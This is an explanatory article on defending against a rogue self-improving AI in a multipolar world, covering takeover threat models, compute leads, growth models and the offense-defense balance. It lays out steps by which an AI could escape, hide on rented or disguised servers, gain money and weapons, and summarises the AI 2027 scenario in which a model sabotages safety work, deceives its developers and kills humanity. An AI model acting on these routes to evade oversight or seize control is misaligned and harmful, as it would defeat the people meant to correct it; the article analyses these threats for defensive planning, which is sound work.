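# Defensive technology against rogue self-improving AI in a multipolar world

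## What a rogue self-improving AI is, and the idea of defending against it

Defensive technology against rogue AI is the set of tools that people, companies and governments could use to find, stop or survive an AI system that has escaped human control. It includes methods for detecting such a system and shutting it down, computers and infrastructure that resist intrusion, protection against engineered disease, AI systems that work for the defenders, and threats of retaliation. Much of this already exists because hospitals, banks and armies need it for other reasons. A rogue self-improving AI differs from the threats they usually face because it might grow more capable from month to month by doing its own research. If many governments or companies have advanced AI, the others might be able to step in when one loses control of a system, whereas nobody else could do much if a single one held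 it all. People who study the question disagree sharply about whether stepping in would work.

### Four terms

A rogue AI is a system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and that they can no longer reliably stop. A coding agent that deletes a customer's database against instructions has malfunctioned, but it is not rogue, because an engineer can end the process and restore a backup. If the same agent had first copied itself to a rented server that its developer cannot find, it would be rogue. The definition does not depend on motive. Researchers call a system aligned when it reliably pursues what the people responsible for it intend, and a rogue system might fail to do so out of hostility or because its task was badly specified.

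Recursive self-improvement means AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which in turn speed up the research. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, gives a detailed example. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, month by month. By September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a model named Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, and each copy is a better AI researcher than any person. They speed up algorithmic progress by only about 50 times, or a year of progress every week, because the company lacks the compute (chips and power) to run enough experiments.

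In a multipolar world, several states, firms or AI systems hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. The scenario starts out roughly like that, with OpenBrain holding 20% of the world's compute, other American companies together holding about half, and OpenBrain's Chinese rival DeepCent holding 10%. This could change, because the White House draws up a plan to seize the trailing American companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share to 50% without any technical advance.

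A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on everyone else. Many impressive leads do not give their holder that much power. In Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Alexander recalls that the United States was once the only country with nuclear weapons and mostly failed to press its advantage. In *AI 2027*, China's leader fears a truly decisive advantage, an American AI that could easily bring about regime change in his country.

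Self-improvement could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum, made this argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024. If every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay constant, so two systems at 110 and 100 become 220 and 200. If growth is faster than exponential, the leader's relative advantage increases. In his worst case, a single discovery, such as an algorithm worth a hundredfold increase in compute, lets whoever finds it make all the other discoveries before anyone else does.

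### The steps to a takeover

A rogue system would normally have to complete a series of steps to overpower everyone else. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a blog essay from Cold Takes, describes ways to complete most of these steps. The essay assumes that AI systems are hostile and covers only whether they could win.

1. Escape. The system gets out from under its developer's control, for instance through security holes in the company's own servers. Monitoring and secure data centers aim to stop it here.
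2. Keep running. It needs machines that nobody will switch off. Human allies could rent them, or the system could fake its records so that a server farm appears to be doing its ordinary work. Shutdown and containment, which means stopping an escaped system from running, spreading or acting, target this step.
3. Gain compute and money. It could trade on markets, sell inventions or steal. Hardening, that is, making banks and data centers difficult to harm or rob, makes this slower.
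4. Improve itself. It does research on better successors, or on running more copies on the same chips. Limits on access to large amounts of compute would obstruct this, and so might a rival state's threat to sabotage the project.
5. Gain means of harm. It develops biological weapons, builds robots or takes over other people's military equipment. Biological and physical defenses belong here.
6. Defeat opposition. It has to beat, divide or intimidate whoever is left, including the AI systems on their side. Defensive AI and deterrence are the last obstacles.

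Each defense aims to block one step, and an attacker must complete them all. If a system had a 70% chance at each of the six steps and the steps were independent, it would complete all six about 12% of the time. But the steps are not independent, and this helps the attacker, since skill at breaking into computers helps with escape, with money and with disabling weapons. The attacker also has an advantage within any one step, because it needs only one route to a dangerous weapon, while the defender has to close every route.

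Cold Takes argues that AI systems of merely human ability could defeat humanity by numbers, without superintelligence. The essay assumes that a system able to do any remote worker's job arrives around 2036, and that training it takes far more compute than running it. The compute that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population, even before the copies earn money to rent more hardware. The essay concedes that people could make things harder for the AIs by unplugging servers, but expects so large a population to find some refuge. The figures rest on estimates built on other estimates, and the argument also assumes that the copies would cooperate with one another, which their number does not establish.

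A rogue AI also doesn't need to escape, and a defense that looks only for escape attempts would miss one that stays where it is. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 never tries to leave its data center, because OpenBrain keeps giving it more responsibility as long as it looks trustworthy, including responsibility for the company's cybersecurity.

### Slow entrenchment and the early blitz

This gives two threat models. In the first, takeover comes well after deployment. Companies, ministries and perhaps armies adopt the system because it is useful, and it behaves well while hiding its goals. It gains influence over factories and robots, and tries to take over only when it expects to win quickly. Cold Takes compares this to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid attacking alone, when they would fail, and wait for a chance to act together. Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, puts the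 earliest date for such a move at 2030, once AI has automated enough of the economy to survive without people. Defenders would have years to act but very little evidence of the threat.

The second model is a "blitz" that starts inside the laboratory, during development or shortly afterwards. The system is superhuman at some things, such as hacking, but only about as good as a person at long-term planning. It exploits existing weaknesses: power grids and payment systems open to cyberattack, known pathogens, and officials vulnerable to blackmail. Its immediate aim is to cause chaos, which would give it room to survive and gather resources.

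A system might gamble on an early attempt because its developer will replace it within months, leaving it little to lose. It might also have a goal well short of ruling the world, or misjudge its chances. Skeptics reply that a capable system would see that the odds were bad and wait, so the world should not count on a failed attempt as a warning. In a blitz, defenders would face a weaker opponent than in the slow version, but they would have only the protection already installed. Hardening done in advance therefore matters most against a blitz. Against slow entrenchment, it matters more to find out what a seemingly well-behaved system is really doing and to avoid giving one system all the important jobs.

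### Defense by many

The idea that many AIs could hold a bad one in check goes back at least to December 2015, when OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit laboratory. OpenAI wrote in its founding statement that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible." The next day, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted a slightly different version from OpenAI's website, which ended "as is possible safely." Most of the later dispute is about how broadly AI can be distributed safely.

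OpenAI's founders made the security argument explicitly. In an interview that Slate Star Codex quotes, the journalist Steven Levy asked whether open AI would empower a Dr. Evil. Sam Altman, a co-chair of OpenAI, answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He saw danger in a single AI far more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it. Elon Musk, the other co-chair, also thought that many AIs were probably better than a few.

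Alexander objected that this works only if progress is slow and control is easy. If AI rose gradually from below human level to above it, the world would get many roughly equal AIs, and he granted that OpenAI's plan made the most sense in that case. In a "hard takeoff", where a system goes from animal level to far beyond human level in a month or so, there would be hardly any time when everyone had a useful AI of their own. The talk of Dr. Evil also assumed that anyone could use such a system at all. Alexander worried more about a careless developer, who skips the years of testing that a careful one would do and so wins any fair race. Publishing the research lets the careless developer use the careful one's results.

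Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, restated the optimistic case to TIME in January 2024. He wanted AI opened up as widely as possible so that progress would be fast and "the bad guys always trail behind." Then, he said, "it's my good AI against your bad AI," with smarter good systems taking down badly behaved ones as police or armies do. The interviewer pointed out that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, which they would not have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that plenty of Americans own powerful weapons too. He also rejected the premise that intelligence brings a wish to dominate, and called the idea that a machine could take over within minutes preposterous. The police analogy is weak because it assumes that the smartest system will be one of the good ones, while others worry about a bad system that is smarter than any of them.

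Buterin's version depends less on that assumption. His November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* introduced d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralized or differential and "acc" for acceleration. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) later defined it as building technologies that shift the offense–defense balance toward defense without handing more power to central authorities. That balance is how much a defender must spend to stop a given amount of spending on attack. He argues that democratic and decentralized societies do best where defense is easy, and that where it is hard, the strongest are likely to end up ruling. The program is therefore meant to make society as a whole harder to hurt, which helps against any attacker. It also addresses a second fear, which Buterin described to 80,000 Hours, that people frightened of AI would put all the power into one organization and create an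 inescapable Big Brother.

### The rival view, and Buterin's reply to it

People who think defense is hopeless tend to conclude either that nobody should build such a system until someone knows how to control it, or that a careful developer should be the first to build one, aligned and strong enough to stop all the others. Besides the speed of takeoff, they worry that a takeover might not allow a second attempt, whereas societies dealt with smog, acid rain and the ozone hole over many years, after the damage had begun. Having many AIs might not help either. Cold Takes argues that a "balance of power" is a reasonable hope for most military technologies, but would be useless if the AIs shared goals that differ from ours and coordinated, because the balance that mattered would then be between AIs and humans.

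The race ending of *AI 2027* describes this kind of failure. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their safety work, but its rival DeepCent is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 becomes the best adviser politicians and generals have ever had, and December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans could plausibly have kept control. By 2030 an AI called Consensus-1 runs the world and is covering prairies and icecaps with factories. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have silently infected almost everyone, then triggers them with a chemical spray and uses drones to hunt down the survivors.

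Buterin (2025) expects superhuman AI to arrive later than the AI 2027 scenario does, but *My response to AI 2027* sets timing aside. He objects that the scenario lets the leading AI's powers grow almost without limit while everyone else's economic and defensive capabilities stay roughly the same. Yet even in this pessimistic world, medicine has cured cancer and aging by 2029. If the strongest AI can turn forests into factories and solar farms by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters against disease. He extends the argument to software and persuasion. A high probability that an attack would partly fail might also deter an AI that already holds a comfortable position, so the defenders do not have to win outright.

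Buterin attaches three conditions. Physical security must be run by local authorities that the dominant AI does not control, that AI must be unable to hack everyone's defenses at once, and it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. If these conditions hold, he thinks policy can increase or reduce the dominant AI's ability to eliminate everyone else. He still favors slowing the arrival of superintelligence, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. But he opposes a race to build one "aligned" hegemon, because if its alignment failed there would be no countermeasures left.

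This seems right as a criticism of the story, but it leaves the defenders with two problems. First, the second-strongest AI has to be on their side, and in *AI 2027* DeepCent starts from model weights it stole from OpenBrain, so its systems might well share the same faults. The second problem is time. By mid-2028 a century has passed inside the Agent-5 collective in six months, so a three-month lead is worth about fifty years of its thinking. Attackers and defenders both still need calendar time to build factories and air filters, so the lead would help more with software than with physical construction. Buterin himself says that defense is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody comes close to keeping up, and his opponents expect that to happen.

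Defending against rogue AI became a practical concern in 2026, when laboratories' agents accessed real systems without authorization. Until then, the debate had been about hypothetical scenarios. Whether any such agent counts as rogue depends on whether its developer could still stop it, and accessing a machine falls far short of keeping control of it, earning money with it, or using it to build a better successor. But defenders now have to work out who would notice these early steps, how fast, and who has the right to switch off someone else's computer.

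## How far ahead a self-improving system could get

People who follow AI usually state a lead in months. If the second-best system can do in October what the best could do in June, the lead is four months. But a four-month lead means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster, so a lead that hardly matters today could be decisive if progress speeds up.

### What a lead in months is worth

Suppose that capability doubles every d months and that the runner-up follows the same path as the leader, L months later. The leader is then L/d doublings ahead, so its capability is 2^(L/d) times the runner-up's. With a doubling time of four months, a four-month lead makes the leader 2 times as capable as the runner-up, and a six-month lead makes it 2.8 times as capable. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same leads make it 16 and 64 times as capable. In Buterin's example of steady exponential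 growth, the doubling time stays constant.

These doubling times are illustrative, but the longer one is close to the recent pace. Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that effective compute has recently grown roughly tenfold a year. Effective compute is the raw amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Tenfold a year means a doubling about every 3.6 months, so a one-month doubling time would be about 3.6 times as fast. At that speed, a six-month lead would be worth nearly 22 months of progress at the recent rate.

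A leader with 64 times the effective compute of its rivals would have less than 64 times their power. Davidson and Houlden cite a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase would give a company about 1,000 times as many AI copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. A 64-fold increase is only six of the roughly twenty doublings in a millionfold increase. Power also depends on factories, armies, money and allies, which do not double each time better software doubles effective compute.

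The lead may also vary by task. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) think acceleration is more likely in tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than in messier work. A system might then be years ahead at finding software flaws but only months ahead at running a supply chain. A small lead could still decide a conflict if a single break-in is enough to win it. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could lead to large differences in power.

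### How large leads are now

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses it to compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI earlier estimated the gap at three months, or 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes it as slightly wider than in October 2025.

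Four months may understate how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI finds that the closed frontier has risen by 14 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes almost seven months. The two figures probably differ because each new closed model scores well above the previous best, so measuring the lag from the date closed models first passed a given level makes open models look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis that compares public benchmarks with private ones, concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that faulty hosting of open models by outside providers may inflate the gap on private benchmarks.

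Open-weight models lag further behind closed models in hacking. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The lead that would matter most is between the best system anywhere and the best one available to defenders, and none of this measures it directly. Defenders who can use a rival company's closed model may be closer to the best system than the open-weight figures suggest. But if the leading laboratory keeps its newest model to itself, defenders may be further behind than those figures suggest, because public scores cover only models that outsiders can test.

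Epoch AI found that progress on the index has sped up once in recent years, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. The index has risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Steady growth on this index corresponds to a roughly constant doubling time, so it does not yet show the shrinking doubling time that would turn a head start of a few months into a huge lead.

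### When progress feeds on itself

To ask whether the doubling time will shrink, economists adapt a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. In a simple version for AI, A is the level of the software and C the amount of compute. Better software gets more AI researchers out of the same chips, so the research workforce has size A·C. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

(A·C)^λ · A^(−β)

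The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. It is normally below 1 because people or programs working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 0.5, four times the workforce makes research only twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) describes how fast ideas become harder to find once the easy ones are gone.

Collecting the powers of A gives C^λ · A^(λ−β). With compute held fixed, progress accelerates when λ exceeds β, because each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires. When β is larger, progress slows down, so full automation of AI research would not by itself produce an explosion. With λ = 0.5, each doubling of software takes about 7% less time than the one before if β = 0.4, and about 7% more if β = 0.6.

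Davidson and Houlden use a more detailed model, in which AI labor and compute for experiments are separate inputs. They start from the day a company deploys AI that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. Their median guess is that software progress immediately becomes 8 times faster, with a range from 2 to 32. They base this partly on a survey of five researchers, whose guesses for the speedup in overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times.

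Whether progress then speeds up further depends on a number Davidson and Houlden call r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. The best data come from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of research effort. They raise this to 2.8 because more efficient training also allows a more capable model, and to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then cut it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have new scales of hardware to try ideas on, and to 1.2 because returns usually worsen as a field matures. Each adjustment changed the estimate by more than 0.2, the difference between the final estimate and 1. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge this and use a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

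Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in ten. They also give about a 40% chance of fitting three years into four months. If that happened, a rival four months behind would be missing three years' worth of progress at recent rates. These estimates assume that nobody pauses for safety or legal reasons and that no compute is added. More compute would speed up progress. Davidson and Houlden ask readers not to put much faith in the specific numbers.

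Cunningham and colleagues find that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, since AI still does only part of the research. A self-sustaining loop would accelerate AI progress with no growth in human labor or compute. They estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to Epoch's index. Research effort must then also grow about 2.7-fold to keep up the pace, or roughly 15% for each point.

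Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure using data from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, and its models had gained 16 points since February 2025. That is a productivity gain of about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, which would make the 9% too high as well. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

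The 15% threshold is also uncertain. It is based on research effort and algorithmic efficiency both tripling every year, but effort may now be growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster but algorithms are not improving faster, each unit of effort yields less, and the threshold would be higher. However, Cunningham and colleagues expect the 9% to rise as models improve, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

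The two papers are compatible, since one describes today's tools and the other describes a company that no longer needs human researchers. For now, a system left alone with a fixed stock of chips would probably progress more slowly over time. A laboratory can delay this by buying more chips, but that would be much harder for a system in hiding.

### A rogue with a laboratory and a rogue on the run

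A rogue AI that stays inside a leading laboratory keeps access to the laboratory's chips, data and experiments. It has the laboratory's full lead and can widen it for as long as the laboratory lets the research continue. A rogue AI that escapes keeps its software but loses access to the data center.

The growth model shows how much this slows the fugitive. Suppose it finds 1% of the compute it had before, and that λ is 0.5. Its software is the same as the laboratory's at first, so it starts out doing research at 0.01^0.5, or one tenth, of the laboratory's speed. If the laboratory doubles its software every month, the fugitive's first doubling takes ten months. The table gives the fugitive's starting speed, as a share of the laboratory's, for other assumptions.

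| Fugitive's share of the laboratory's compute | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 32% | 20% |
| 1% | 25% | 10% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 13% | 3% | 0.8% |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows how much compute a fugitive system could rent or steal, or the value of λ, for which Davidson and Houlden use a median of 0.6. A small λ would make the lack of chips less of a handicap, but it would also make an explosion less likely, because λ must exceed β for progress to accelerate.

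Human researchers have estimated a smaller handicap. Davidson and Houlden report that some researchers interviewed by the *AI 2027* team expected to progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. But they were imagining the same number of people running fewer experiments. An escaped AI with less compute would have both fewer experiments and fewer AI researchers, because the AI researchers run on the same chips as the experiments.

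Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments used the rest. They also cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale. As an extreme case, they describe a model in which better algorithms stop helping beyond a limit set by the compute available for training, so capability can never exceed the square of that compute. In that model, a fugitive AI with 1% of the laboratory's chips would have a capability ceiling 10,000 times lower than the laboratory's. The real limit is probably less severe, but a fugitive AI could still discover excellent algorithms and be unable to train a model that benefits from them.

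The escaped system would therefore lose its head start. Suppose it escapes with software four months ahead of a rival company's, which is a factor of 16 at a doubling time of one month. Suppose also that λ and β are both 0.5, so that doubling times stay constant, and that the rival has as much compute as the laboratory. Each month the rival completes one doubling and the escaped system completes a tenth of one, so the rival catches up after about four and a half months. The laboratory is never behind if it still has its own copy of the model, though it would have good reason not to trust that copy.

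This reassurance depends on the rivals continuing to improve and on the escaped system remaining short of compute. With a quarter of the laboratory's compute and λ = 0.5, it would work at half the laboratory's speed. An escaped system also doesn't need to be ahead of the best AI company to harm a hospital whose software is years out of date. But a system still running in a leading data center poses a greater risk of overtaking everyone by improving itself than an escaped one does.

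### Whether six months is too much

In the comments under Buterin's essay on *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson argued about how large a lead defenders could survive. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, conceded to Buterin that careful preparation could defeat any particular method of takeover, such as a bioweapon, and that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could prepare fast enough. But he thought a six-month lead was probably too big, because the stronger AI might come up with a strategy the defenders had missed or find a way to sabotage their countermeasures.

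He wrote that he would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier even during the intelligence explosion. At least one of them would still need a trustworthy AI, and he expected the extra work of making one to set a company back by more than three months, which is outside the margin he considers tolerable.

Davidson replied that a takeover and a broad defense would both need physical infrastructure, which takes years to build, so a six-month delay seemed fine. He also drew the political conclusion that, if Buterin is right, a world where only one laboratory solves alignment looks much better than people assume, and merging all AI projects into one looks worse. Davidson takes fast software progress seriously. A month later, he and Houlden published their estimate of a 40% chance of three years' progress in four months. He and Kokotajlo disagree mainly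 about how much fast software progress would speed up change in the physical world.

The lead formula also works for factories and robots, with their own doubling time. If industrial capacity doubles once a year, a six-month lead makes the leader's industry 1.4 times as large as the follower's, which a defender could well survive. If robots that build robots cut the doubling time to two months, the same lead makes it 8 times as large. These figures are again illustrations, but Davidson's reply depends on physical growth staying slow compared with the lead, even after AI has transformed research.

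It also needs a defender who is already building defenses. Kokotajlo imagines that during 2028 the leading companies buy, partner with or crush their competitors, so the rival six months behind is no longer a separate power. And if everyone trusts the leading system for two years while it builds factories, the defenders are two and a half years late, however close their software is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, raised a similar doubt in the same discussion when he asked where the AI was that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it beforehand.

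Davidson's argument seems right for a rogue AI that must build its own economy before it can do without people, as long as someone sees the threat and responds. It applies less well to a sudden early attack, or to a system to which governments have already handed their factories and armies. In those cases the attacker can skip the years of construction, and Kokotajlo's worry about a strategy nobody thought of matters more.

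### Whether hiding and improving first wins

According to a more pessimistic argument, a multipolar world is unstable even if every AI obeys its owner. As more people acquire systems that can improve themselves, someone will eventually tell theirs to hide, improve and take over. That AI could hide self-replicating factories underground or even off the Earth, and keep inventing weapons until one works. Causing a surprise explosion is easier than preventing one, so whoever gives up restraint first probably wins. A rogue AI could carry out the same plan without an owner's order.

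The growth model counts against the middle step, because a hidden project would normally fall behind the systems it needs to beat. Hiding reduces the compute a project can use, and compute drives the improvement. With λ and β at 0.5, a hidden project with 1% of a leading laboratory's chips would complete one doubling while the laboratory completed ten. After ten months, the hidden project would be twice as good as before, and the laboratory would be about 1,000 times as good. Expanding the hidden factories would help, but large factories need ore, power and transport, which are hard to conceal.

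The argument is also in tension with its supporters' usual assumption that the first government or company with advanced AI could not easily stop everyone else from building it too. If that assumption is right, the first attacker should find it just as hard to disable everyone else. If a first strike would reliably win, a responsible leader could have used the same advantage earlier to prevent rivals from emerging. Supporters can answer that such a move might be possible but bloody, and that decent governments would put it off until someone worse acted. That is plausible, but the argument is then about who is willing to strike, and secret self-improvement adds little to it.

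Hiding would be worthwhile under two conditions, one of which is a sudden breakthrough. In Buterin's worst case, a new algorithm is worth a hundredfold increase in compute, which would fully offset having only 1% of the chips. Davidson and Houlden's model assumes smooth trends, and they acknowledge that it leaves out such leaps. The large laboratories do far more research, so they are more likely to make a breakthrough first, but this is not guaranteed.

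A project could also pull ahead if everyone else stopped. If the laboratories froze their software under a treaty and one hidden project kept going, it would have to improve its software a hundredfold to make up for having fewer chips. That takes between six and seven doublings, or about five and a half years at ten months each, and less if its progress accelerated. A long pause would therefore be safe only if governments could find hidden compute before the project caught up.

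## Whether attack or defense has the advantage

A rogue AI might lose despite a lead of months if defending is much cheaper than attacking, or win without a lead if attacking is cheaper. This relative cost is the offense–defense balance, which Buterin's d/acc program tries to shift toward defense. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, the political scientists Glaser and Kaufmann define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If it takes $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1, and a defender can hold out with a little over a third of the attacker's budget.

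Whether attack or defense has the advantage depends on the kind of conflict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology, and that AI may increase that advantage. It also warns that defensive AI can shift the balance unpredictably, because a tool that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders.

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that the ratio also often changes within one kind of conflict as both sides spend more. Even if $3 million beats $1 million, $6 million may not beat $2 million. A wall along half a border does little good if the attacker can go around it, so a defender who pays for the other half gets much more than twice the protection. The Maginot Line, France's fortifications along part of its eastern border, did not cover the Belgian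 border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe model an invasion across a front with ten points. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker masses its troops at a few points and breaks through wherever it has more than twice the defender's numbers. One unit is the most troops that can usefully attack at a single point. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends everything to a single point held by a tenth of a unit, and 0.8 units get through after losses. With two units each, 1.2 get through. With five units each, none get through, because the defender has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop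 the densest possible attack.

Software flaws follow a similar pattern. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them, and the defender enough to find D. Both search at random, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. The average number of flaws that only the attacker knows is then

min(N, A) · (N − min(N, D)) / N

This is the number of flaws the attacker finds, multiplied by the share the defender has missed. The table shows the results for ten flaws and equal effort by both sides. The last column assumes that each side finds exactly the number given.

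| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Average number known only to the attacker | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

At first, more effort on both sides helps the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later it helps the defender, because fewer flaws are left for it to miss. But the last column shows that an attacker that needs only one flaw is just as likely to have one the defender missed when both sides have found nine as when both have found one. Fixing most of the flaws would therefore achieve very little against a rogue AI that needs only a single break-in, and nearly all the benefit would come from fixing the last one. Once the defender has fixed them all, the attacker gains nothing from extra effort, however far ahead it is.

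Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern. Attacks on a fully defended point must fail, and the defender must be able to defend every point fully. Until the defender has done so, there must be gaps that the attacker can exploit. Finally, the attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point, but do real damage if it succeeds at even one.

Missile defense probably doesn't meet the condition that the defender can cover everything. If a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, an average of two missiles get through in an attack of ten, and twenty in an attack of a hundred. The ship can't fill the air around it with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way and endanger friendly forces. The attacker therefore keeps gaining as it adds missiles, even if the ship adds interceptors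 to match. Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain, but they think defensive drones might eventually fill the airspace around a target, because drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

### Whether defenders can close every gap

The software model assumes that no new flaws appear. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) examines what happens without that assumption when defenders repeatedly search for attacks on an AI system and repair what they find. The paper first assumes that there is a fixed number of possible attacks, N, that each unrepaired attack has at least a probability ε of being found in any round, and that repairs work and last. The chance that any attack is still open after t rounds is then at most N(1 − ε)^t, which shrinks toward zero as t grows. With 1,000 possible attacks and a 1% chance of finding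 each one per round, 1,152 rounds are enough to be 99% sure of having closed them all.

The result changes if new attacks keep becoming possible, for instance because the AI system accepts longer and longer inputs. Defenders still stop each attack eventually, but some other attack may always be open, and a persistent attacker can keep looking for it. To reach the bottom row of the table, defenders must then repair flaws faster than programmers, human or AI, create them. The repairs also have to last, and Majumdar and Chavan point out that further training can undo a model's earlier protection.

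Defenders must also invest in security. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument to organizations that lag behind in security. If attackers invest and defenders do not, the attackers gain the advantage, and the phase that favors defense never arrives. Leading technology companies will probably invest, but a small hospital might not.

A large organization can also spend heavily and still spread its defenses too thin. In the game-theoretic model of *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a company divides its security budget among many points of entry. As the number of entry points grows, the risk of a breach approaches what it would be with no effective defense, unless a warning at one point improves detection at the others. In a multipolar world, that would require rival companies and governments to share warnings, including ones that embarrass them.

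### One open route

The usual argument that attack has the advantage is that an attacker needs only one open route. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies this argument to computer security and adds that AI could carry out an attack in minutes, before any person responds. The "single domain theorem" extends it to world takeover. If an attacker can win in one domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, defenses in the other domains make no difference. For example, even if vaccines and bank security were excellent, a system might escape, persuade someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fire the weapon once, and threaten to fire again unless people obey.

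Small risks add up. If there are ten independent routes and each has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Defenders would have to reduce the risk on each route to about 0.5% to get the total below 5%.

The theorem is true almost by definition, so its importance depends on whether any single route is enough. Robbing a bank would give a rogue AI money but not control of a country. A pandemic might kill most people and still be a mistake for an AI that needs people to run its power plants. Many routes are only steps, several of which the attacker has to combine.

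The 40% figure also depends on the routes being independent. If all ten required the same ability, such as deceiving people over many months, they would tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the total risk would be only 5%. Defenders would then do better to counter that one ability than to guard ten routes separately.

### Layers, and what they have in common

Defenders can also put several obstacles on the same route, so that no single one has to be very good. Safety engineers call this the Swiss cheese model, because each slice has holes but a stack of slices may have none that go all the way through. If three independent layers each fail 10% of the time, all three fail at once 0.1% of the time. With three layers like this on each of the ten routes, the total risk would be about 1%.

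Layers are rarely independent, though. Suppose that 2% of the time, a shared cause defeats all three at once. The chance that they all fail is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%, which is 21 times the 0.1% for independent layers. If each layer failed only 5% of the time, the total would still be about 2.0%. Removing the shared cause would bring it back to 0.1%, even with the original layers.

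Three monitoring programs built on the same AI model could all fail for the same reason, as could three security systems that trust the same administrator. An intelligent attacker would also look for such weaknesses, whereas the holes in the Swiss cheese model line up by chance. The 2% estimate might be fair for accidents but far too low for a rogue AI that has studied the defenses. The best reason for having many developers may therefore be that their systems fail in different ways, an advantage they would lose if they copied or stole each other's models.

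### Whether the balance rarely changes

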